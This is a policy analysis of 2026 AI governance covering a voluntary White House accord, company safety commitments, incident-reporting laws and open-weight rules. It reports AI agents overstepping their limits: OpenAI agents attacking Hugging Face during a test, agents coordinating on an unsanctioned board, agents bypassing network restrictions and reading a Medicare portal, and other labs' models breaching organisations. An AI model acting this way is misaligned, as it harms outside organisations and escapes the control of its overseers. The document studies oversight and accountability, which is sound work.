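On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it creates no new legal requirements.

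Each signatory agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities during training and use, and to prevent them from hacking into systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and so does an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

If an agent in training tries to reach a website outside its test network, the company's monitoring should detect the attempt, and the internal team should find out why the agent got that far. If the team misses the problem or plays it down, the auditor may still find it and tell the board. The structure is sensible, and most of it would work equally well for a model that customers use only in Asia.

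Auditing is the accord's weak point. The accord sets no single testing method and names no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Public companies also hire their own financial auditors, but those auditors are legally required to check certain things, and regulators can punish them for bad work. An AI auditor under the accord has no such rules to cite when a client objects. In October, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, which could serve as a partial checklist. The practices include using independent external auditors and resuming a training run only when the company's own leadership is satisfied with the risk, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026).

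For the first two months, the administration did not say how it would monitor the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December and announced a timetable. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting their controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and each "will aim to" have held a board committee meeting on its compliance.

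These are targets, and the first was still four weeks away when the White House announced them, so it is too early to say whether the signatories will keep the accord. Outsiders will easily see whether a company has named an auditor, but they will learn much less about what the auditor found unless the companies publish the reports. The task force must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its report is therefore due around the beginning of February and could compare the companies' promises with their results.

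### How companies scored against their promises

The most detailed study of whether companies kept such promises covers the 2023 White House commitments. Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who find flaws. They looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 answers and agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

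The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft. Wang and colleagues give two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits their other results. Eleven companies scored zero, and none of the other five met more than two of the three criteria. The average for third-party reporting of flaws was 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, which they did through their agreements with the US institute.

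A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. A developer may guard its weights well but say little about it, because publishing the details could help a thief. Most of the commitments also did not require companies to publish proof. Still, at least one company provided evidence on each of the three criteria for weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

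Some of the high scores are less impressive than they look. The average for marking AI-generated images and audio was 92%, but half the companies had no models that generate either and passed without doing anything. The average among the other eight was 84%. Every company reported what its models could do, which companies also do to advertise their products. The study does not estimate what the companies would have done without the commitments, so it cannot show how much the commitments changed their behavior.

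Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suit the kind of company making them, and let the public check the results. The 2026 accord follows some of this advice. Its commitment to a board committee is more precise than a promise to protect children or advance privacy, because a company either has such a committee or does not. But the accord treats Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, the same way as OpenAI.

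*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The frameworks scored low, and their commitments were often so vague that a reader could not predict what the company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

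Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores were to be expected, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods. They also graded documents rather than conduct, and a careful company can write a bad framework. But vague wording matters now that some US states require developers to follow their own frameworks, because an attorney general cannot easily prove that a company broke a promise to take "appropriate" measures.

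### Whether a promise to pause survives competition

Companies give up fairly little by promising to test and report, so a better test of voluntary commitments is whether a company will stop work while its competitors continue. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic made an unusually clear promise to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, and not to resume until the safeguards caught up.

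Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI had already made a similar exception in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

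The case for such conditions is that a pause by one developer may achieve little. If the most careful company stops and the others carry on, the public faces nearly the same danger, and the careful company has less money and influence to improve matters. This argument is reasonable, but the conditions leave very little of the promise, because leads at the frontier are often short and the company judges for itself whether it has one. Every developer can also make the same argument about the others, so none would stop even if all would prefer to.

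Anthropic faced no legal penalty for the change, and a foreign government that had relied on the old pledge had no way to object. This is the main weakness of voluntary commitments for host markets. A government may learn that a safeguard is gone only after the company has removed it.

Both companies nevertheless paused some of their work later in 2026, after their models had entered other organisations' systems. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had suspended some reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, as it explained on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

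These pauses showed that the companies could halt particular kinds of risky work without a law or an unconditional pledge, though it probably helped that each company's main competitor was dealing with similar trouble at the same time. The pauses do not show that a company would give up a product. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra two days later.

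OpenAI's next pause, announced after an agent got around network restrictions on 20 September, was broader. The company said it would suspend other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and it did not give an outside body the power to make that decision.

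The best evidence of restraint is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October, but it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI presumably gave up sales by holding it back, while competitors were free to release their own models. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold it, because a model that exceeds its instructions might have driven customers away or led them to sue. It is hard to know whether OpenAI would also have withheld a model that behaved perfectly for paying customers but was very good at helping someone make a pathogen.

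Anthropic paused some work six months after dropping its pledge to pause, so the written promise was probably not the deciding factor. Recent incidents and public attention seem to have mattered more. Such pressure can influence a company in any country, but it usually comes after something has gone wrong.

Amodei calls for industry coordination because companies would find it easier to pause if they knew that others would too. But an agreement between competitors to slow down could breach competition law unless a government approved it, and an agreement among American companies would not cover Chinese developers.

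### How a promise becomes enforceable

A voluntary promise can become legally enforceable if a company uses it to sell something. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. If a developer told hospitals that outside experts test each of its models before release, but the experts had tested only half of them, the FTC could bring a case over the false claim, even though no law required the tests.

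The FTC has long enforced companies' privacy promises in this way. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, so it obtains an order and seeks penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order, which took effect in 2012, to settle a case about misleading privacy claims. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the order. That seven-year process would span several generations of frontier models.

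European consumer law can also apply to a promise a company made elsewhere. Under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, a company that says it is bound by a code of conduct and then breaks it may be misleading consumers. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, and the breach must be likely to affect what consumers buy. A promise to hire an auditor by a certain date might qualify, but a statement that a company "will aim to" hold a meeting almost certainly would not. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, which may partly explain the weak wording that Stelling and colleagues found.

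Customers can also write a promise into a contract. A bank might require a developer to report any serious security problem within three days and to pay compensation if it doesn't. Contracts can be easier to enforce abroad than a regulator's fine, because foreign courts often enforce private judgments. Many commercial contracts also send disputes to arbitration, and most countries have agreed by treaty to enforce arbitration awards.

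But only a large customer can negotiate such terms, since most customers have to accept the developer's standard contract. A contract also generally protects only the people who signed it. If a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital that has no contract with the developer, the hospital cannot sue over the bank's clause.

Governments have more bargaining power as buyers, and can make testing or incident reports a condition of sale. Japan's purchasing guideline does some of this. But they can also use this power against a company's safety commitments, as the US government did when it dropped Anthropic's models over the company's limits on military and surveillance uses.

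The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the voluntary commitment most closely tied to binding law. A company that signs the Code can use it to show how it meets its duties under the AI Act, and the Commission must take the company's commitments into account when setting a fine. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

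The Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025, contained 26 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others were small companies with no model near the systemic-risk threshold, so the total overstates how widely frontier developers accepted the Code. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the list.

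xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to other parts of the Code, particularly on copyright. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. For the dangers that concern frontier regulation, this matters less than it might seem, because xAI accepted the chapter that deals with them.

Meta refused to sign the Code at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Code does contain more detail than the Act, as it was meant to. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it has to work out its own way of doing so and defend it to the Commission.

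The main difference between the Code and the American accord is that a company that stopped following the Code would still have to explain to the Commission how it was managing the same risks, while a company that left the accord would have no remaining duty under it.

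## Incident reporting, tested on the AI incidents of 2026

Companies can drop their promises and tests can miss dangers, so governments also need to learn quickly when a model causes trouble. An incident report lets them warn other possible victims and press the developer to fix the cause. In 2026, AI agents from several American developers entered outside organisations' computer systems, at least once in another country. Most countries had no incident reporting law, and the laws that existed were new.

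### What the reporting duties require

A reporting duty defines which events must be reported, by whom, to whom and how soon. The deadline usually runs from the day the company learns of the event, so a developer that never checks its logs may never have to report. If an AI agent damages a hospital's network on 1 March and the agent's developer notices on 1 May, a 15-day deadline expires on 16 May.

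The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or to a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

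Article 73 of the Act sets reporting deadlines in days, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software. The deadlines for frontier models come from the Code of Practice. A company that signed the Code's safety chapter has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach (including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights), ten to report a death and fifteen to report most other harms. It can send a short first report and add to it later.

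California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers deaths or injuries caused by unauthorised access to a model's weights or by loss of control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, summarises as the death or injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. Even if nobody is hurt, developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

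South Korea's AI Basic Act has no comparable report. Article 32, which covers the largest models, sets no deadline for reporting a particular incident.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of GPAI models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Operators of the largest models |
| Harm threshold | Serious harm of the kinds listed in the Act; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury, catastrophic harm, or certain deception of the developer | None in Article 32 |
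| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None for a single incident |
| Who receives the report | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, the appropriate police or safety authority | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| What can follow | Questions, evaluation, corrective measures, fines | Anonymous yearly summaries from 2027; the attorney general can sue over a missing report | A corrective order, and a fine for ignoring it |

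From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will use California's definition and require reports within 72 hours. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. Elsewhere, Schwab and colleagues found, reporting duties come from older laws, such as financial laws, and mostly bind the companies that use AI. A bank might have to report a failure of its AI tool, while the developer of the underlying model would not have to report anything.

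### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, has its headquarters in New York and an office in Paris. OpenAI's agents attacked it from 11 to 13 July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face detected, contained and, on 16 July, disclosed the intrusion. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, at least four days after Hugging Face learned of the attack. OpenAI announced this the next day in a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*.

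SB 53 had been in force in OpenAI's home state since 1 January. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the law's rule on deception could have applied. The exception for tests of deception may not apply, because OpenAI was evaluating the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, not their willingness to deceive OpenAI.

It is less clear that the agents deceived OpenAI. In its August investigation of the attack, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. Using the board might count as getting around OpenAI's controls, but a court would have to decide whether it was deceptive and whether it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If it met all these conditions, OpenAI had until 4 August to tell California. The law does not require anyone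 to publish these reports, so outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI filed one.

The European duty to report already applied in July, as Soares notes, but the Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers, so it could not have made OpenAI answer questions. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models during testing.

The attack doesn't fit the Act's definition of a serious incident well. Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure, and it is unclear whether a break-in at a software company counts as serious harm to property. The attack would more easily count as a cyberattack under the Code, which OpenAI has signed. OpenAI would then have had until 25 July to report. It told the Commission before its public statement of 21 July, so it would have met the deadline if what it sent counted as a report. The Commission later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their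 incidents.

American states used older laws with broader scope. In August, 15 states asked OpenAI for more information, according to City & State PA (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served the company with an investigative subpoena in September. On 16 November he sued it for public nuisance and breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither claim required him to show that the attack met SB 53's threshold. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

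Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI monitor its agents and test them in secure environments. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he also seeks $2,500 for each violation. He says the attack was one of 80 known incidents. If the court counted each incident as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000, so the order on testing would matter far more to OpenAI than the money.

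### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and read both public and non-public files. On 23 November the Australian government released nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which summarises the messages. Some other reports use the US date for the breach, 18 June.

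| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally | 54 |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles and does not mention it | 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
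| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells Australia's signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has made it public | 97 |

By the time of the meeting with Marles, reported in Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026), OpenAI had known about the breach for about three weeks. A European-style deadline of five days would have required a report by about 17 August, and a Californian one of 15 days by about 27 August. With either deadline, Australia would have learned of the breach before the meeting, but OpenAI would still have taken 54 days to notice it.

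The Australian government also took nine days to pass the news from Services Australia to the prime minister's office. OpenAI had sent its email to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws, and the agency at first rated the incident as low impact. A law that named a responsible office, staffed around the clock, would probably have helped as much as a deadline.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had waited so it could understand more of the facts. He accepted that it should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. A developer's report may be the only warning for a victim that hasn't noticed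 an attack.

Reporting an incident early to a government does not guarantee that the public will hear about it promptly. On 18 September the head of security at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. Officials may have good reasons for this, such as needing time to repair the system, but they may also want to avoid embarrassment.

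In June, no Australian law required OpenAI to report the breach. Australia's privacy law makes organisations report serious leaks of personal information they hold, but the portal belonged to Services Australia, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had read personal information. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that notifying Australia was currently voluntary.

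Foreign reporting laws would not have helped much. California's SB 53 applied to OpenAI but may not have required a report, because the breach caused no known injury and the agent got around an Australian agency's controls without obviously deceiving OpenAI. Even if OpenAI had owed California a report, the state would have had no duty to warn Australia. It is doubtful that reading statistical files in Australia counted as a serious incident under the EU's AI Act, or that the Act's reporting duty covered harm outside Europe.

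Australia could still have considered a prosecution for unauthorised access to restricted data. But prosecutors would have had to prove that a person or the company had intention or knowledge, since an AI agent is not a legal person. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, expected this to be very difficult when an agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw. In November the federal police said that nobody had formally reported a crime and that they had not opened a criminal investigation.

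The Australian government therefore depended heavily on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI offered to brief the agency's security staff, and Kwon travelled from the United States to appear before the inquiry. A company with less business in Australia might not have done either.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. It plans to make AI companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, in which an AI system acts in ways its developer or user did not intend. A new regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that fail to report rapidly or that refuse independent checks of their models. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm.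 Such an offence would largely avoid the problem of proving intent.

The government expects to introduce the bill in 2027, so Australia still had no such duty in early December 2026. A new law would also be hard to enforce against a foreign developer, though OpenAI at least has staff and customers in Australia. The government is also encouraging AI companies to train models there, partly because it thinks this would give it more influence over them.

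### Other disclosures and the official inquiries

Other developers found similar problems. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta said in August that one of its models had hacked another company, according to a BBC report that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Mynavi News reports that Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems without permission during a safety test in May.

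Incidents also occurred during government testing. Schwab and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

The total number of incidents is unclear. Bonta refers to 80 known incidents at OpenAI, while the company told the Australian inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide. Both figures could be right, because one incident can affect several organisations. Sidhu and colleagues point out that there is no agreed rule for whether repeated failures with the same cause count as one incident or many. Without one, a careful company that counts every victim separately could look worse than a competitor that reports them together.

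By early December the official inquiries had published few findings. Australia released the review's recommendations but not the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Marles said the report showed that Australia had "really good" cybersecurity protections, which is hard to reconcile with a breach the government learned about from OpenAI.

No court has ruled on Bonta's allegations. His office says it cannot determine the full scope of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Much of the public evidence about the incidents therefore still comes from the companies.

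### What the rules leave out

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) compared the EU and Californian rules as they stood in April. Drawing partly on rules from finance and public health, they also designed a test of when an incident needs an international response and applied it to ten incidents. Under this test, five incidents warranted an international response, two warranted only an alert and three warranted neither.

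They found that neither law imposes a general duty to report near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. In one of their examples, researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The harm was small, but a criminal could have done much more with the same access. The Medicare breach is similar, since an agent that can read internal files on a statistics portal might get into a more important system next time.

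The problem is worst when a developer can detect a danger but not the harm it causes. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer may notice at once but not know what the thieves do with them. Yet SB 53's rule on weights requires a report only after the theft has led to death or bodily injury. Gomez and colleagues write that property damage is also enough, but the text that Sidhu and colleagues quote does not include it. International health rules are stricter and require countries to report a single case of smallpox without waiting for deaths.

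Gomez and colleagues judge the European system slightly too harshly, because the Code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches covers the theft of model weights even if nobody has yet been hurt. But the Code binds only the companies that signed it.

Both laws also assess incidents one at a time. Ten small break-ins with the same cause might each fall below the threshold, although together they would show that a developer could not control its agents. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and other financial companies to assess computer incidents with the same root cause together. A similar rule for AI could have required OpenAI to report its incidents as a group, even if it did not have to report any of them individually.

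The laws do not treat irreversible harm as a separate reason to report. Nobody can recall stolen model weights or a leaked medical record, even if the immediate damage is modest. The EU's definition mentions irreversibility only to narrow the duty, since a disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. A cyberattack that cut off a city's electricity for two days might not qualify under that heading if the power company then fully restored service, though it could still qualify because of harm to people or property.

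Broader duties would produce many more reports. OpenAI said in October that it was using about 7,000 specialised chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, to search its records for misaligned behaviour. A regulator with a few dozen staff could not investigate every odd action such a search found. Australia will face this problem if it requires companies to report all misaligned behaviour. A duty to report any unauthorised entry into an outside organisation's systems would be easier to apply and would have covered both the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents, but it would still miss dangers inside the developer's own network.

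Penalties can also make companies more reluctant to report. Aviation investigators look into near misses without assigning blame, so that pilots and airlines have less reason to hide them. AI developers need a similar incentive, since they often know the most about a danger and have the most to lose by disclosing it. But a company that carelessly let its agents attack a hospital should not escape responsibility by reporting it promptly. One option is to punish concealment heavily and limit how prosecutors can use the first report. Otherwise, company lawyers will want to check every fact before the company sends that report, which would cause the same kind of delay as in the Medicare case.

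## Internal use, open weights and government use

Most rules for frontier models are designed for companies that offer the models as a service. The regulator can see the service, question the company and order it to stop. This approach does not work when a developer keeps a model for its own staff, publishes the weights for anyone to copy, or supplies a model to an army or intelligence agency.

### Models that stay inside the company

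Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. The gap is usually shorter now. METR estimated in early 2026 that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average. But a developer could keep a model to itself permanently, for example because the model speeds up research and the developer does not want to help its competitors.

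Internal models can be more dangerous than the versions customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that researchers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Staff may also let a model change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. The model could then act on its own, for instance by sabotaging the training of its successor. An employee could also steal the weights or use the model to plan an attack.

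### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use

The European Commission says the EU AI Act covers some models that a company uses only in its own processes. The Act never mentions internal deployment, so whether it covers these models depends on how several of its definitions are read together. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out the arguments for and against.

The argument that the Act covers internal use starts with its rules on AI systems, meaning models together with the software and tools around them. The Act applies to a provider that puts a system into service in the EU, which under Article 3(11) includes supplying it "for own use". A developer that gives its Paris staff a coding agent built on an unreleased model has therefore put a system into service.

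However, the duties for frontier developers concern models, and Article 2 applies to models only when a provider places them on the market. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Staff can do little with a bare model, so almost any serious internal use would involve a system and bring the model under the Act.

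The contrary reading relies on the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market", which few people would use for a tool that never leaves the company. The Act's definition of a GPAI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer whose staff use a model to design the next one could argue that this is research or development. Recital 97 has a further exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

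Pistillo replies that the exclusion in Article 2(8) for research before release covers work on a model that nobody is using yet, not work that staff do with a finished model. Article 2(6) excludes only models and systems built and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". To distinguish this from research aimed at a product, he compares the Act with EU chemicals law, which treats research as scientific if it uses less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions. By analogy, a small model trained to demonstrate deceptive behaviour would be exempt, but a model that improves the company's training methods would not. He accepts that scale is an imperfect guide, because some scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous.

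Pistillo has the better argument about a general-purpose model that the company already uses in its daily work. A company that sells AI models would also struggle to show that the research behind them was not essential to its products. But the crucial step in the argument relies on Recital 97, and a recital can help to interpret a law but cannot override its articles. Pistillo uses this rule to discount a different recital that would widen the research exemption, and a developer's lawyers could use it against Recital 97.

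Location also matters. Pistillo thinks the Act could apply if a company ran a system outside Europe and its staff in Europe used the results. If the company kept both the model and the results in California, the Commission would have very little basis for a case.

### What California requires

SB 53 counts a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to someone outside the company, so the developer need not publish a transparency report before then. But large developers must publish frameworks that explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also review their safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally".

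The California Legislature's *SB 53 artificial intelligence models large developers* also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to register with the state's financial regulator and renew the registration every two years.

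These are the most explicit rules on internal use that Kwon and Casper found, but they leave a lot to the company's judgment. Neither state defines "extensively", and each developer decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the model might be much more capable, but if the company considers each change minor, it need not disclose anything until the next summary. The state also receives only the company's summary, not the test data behind it.

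Delaney and colleagues propose filling some of these gaps with a standard report on means, motive and opportunity, first for the model and then for employees. For a model, means are its dangerous capabilities, motive is any sign that it would use them, and opportunity is what it can access and how it is supervised. Regulators would receive the section on employees in confidence, because it could show a thief which defences were weak. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes a similar list of capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. A standard report would make it harder for developers to leave out awkward subjects, although they would still write it themselves.

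### What a foreign regulator could learn

If a developer in San Francisco used a new model for four months without offering it to anyone else, a regulator in Canberra could not buy access to the model, interview customers or read reviews. It could read the company's published framework, but that describes the company's procedures and contains little or no information about this model. The developer would send its quarterly summary to California's state government.

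California might not be able to help foreign authorities much. The text the California Legislature passed lets state officials send incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not list any foreign authority. The sharing provision does not mention the quarterly summaries. Before sending a report, officials must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

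The European AI Office is better placed, at least with companies that signed the Code of Practice. It receives their safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents, even if the model involved was never released. But Kwon and Casper point out that the detailed report on a model's capabilities and tests is due only when the company places the model on the market. The AI Office could ask for more, but only if it suspected that the model existed. A regulator needs facts about a model to show that the law applies, but it may have no right to demand those facts until it has shown this.

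In practice, a foreign regulator would probably learn about the model from an employee, a leak or an incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

### The EU's exemptions for open models

Regulators can easily find out that an open-weight model exists, but they will find it hard to control because nobody can recall the copies. The developer also cannot monitor use on other people's computers, so it may never learn of an incident that it would otherwise have to report.

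The EU's AI Act has lighter rules for open-source general-purpose AI models. Under Article 53, their developers do not have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office or for businesses that build on the model. They also do not need an authorised representative in the EU, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use.

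These exemptions are sensible for small models, because publishing a model already gives outsiders much of the information the documentation would contain. They do not apply to models with systemic risk, whose developers must meet all the duties.

The full set of duties is still a poor fit for open weights, because almost everything the Act can do about an open-weight model has to happen before publication. The developer can test the model and train it to refuse dangerous requests, but users can remove that training later. Removing it would normally take far less than a third of the original compute, so those users would not become providers with duties of their own under the Act. The duty to protect the model against theft also achieves nothing once anyone can download it.

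### What Kimi K3 could do

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it has 2.8 trillion parameters. On 23 July the British and American testing institutes published a joint assessment of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, based on two tests (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

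In the first test, ExploitBench, models had to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at cyberattacks. But K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

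The second test used a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models.

The assessment was preliminary, and the simulation was easier than many real networks. It had no active defenders, gave models initial access and contained a deliberate path to the target. K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%.

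Even a low success rate could be enough for a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, ten attempts would give about a 65% chance of at least one success. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a full attempt cost about £65 in a British test of earlier models on a similar exercise.

The comparison also overstates the danger of the closed models in public use, because the testers had switched off those models' safeguards. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An ordinary criminal can therefore get much closer to K3's full ability than to a closed model's, so the practical difference between them is smaller than it appears from the scores.

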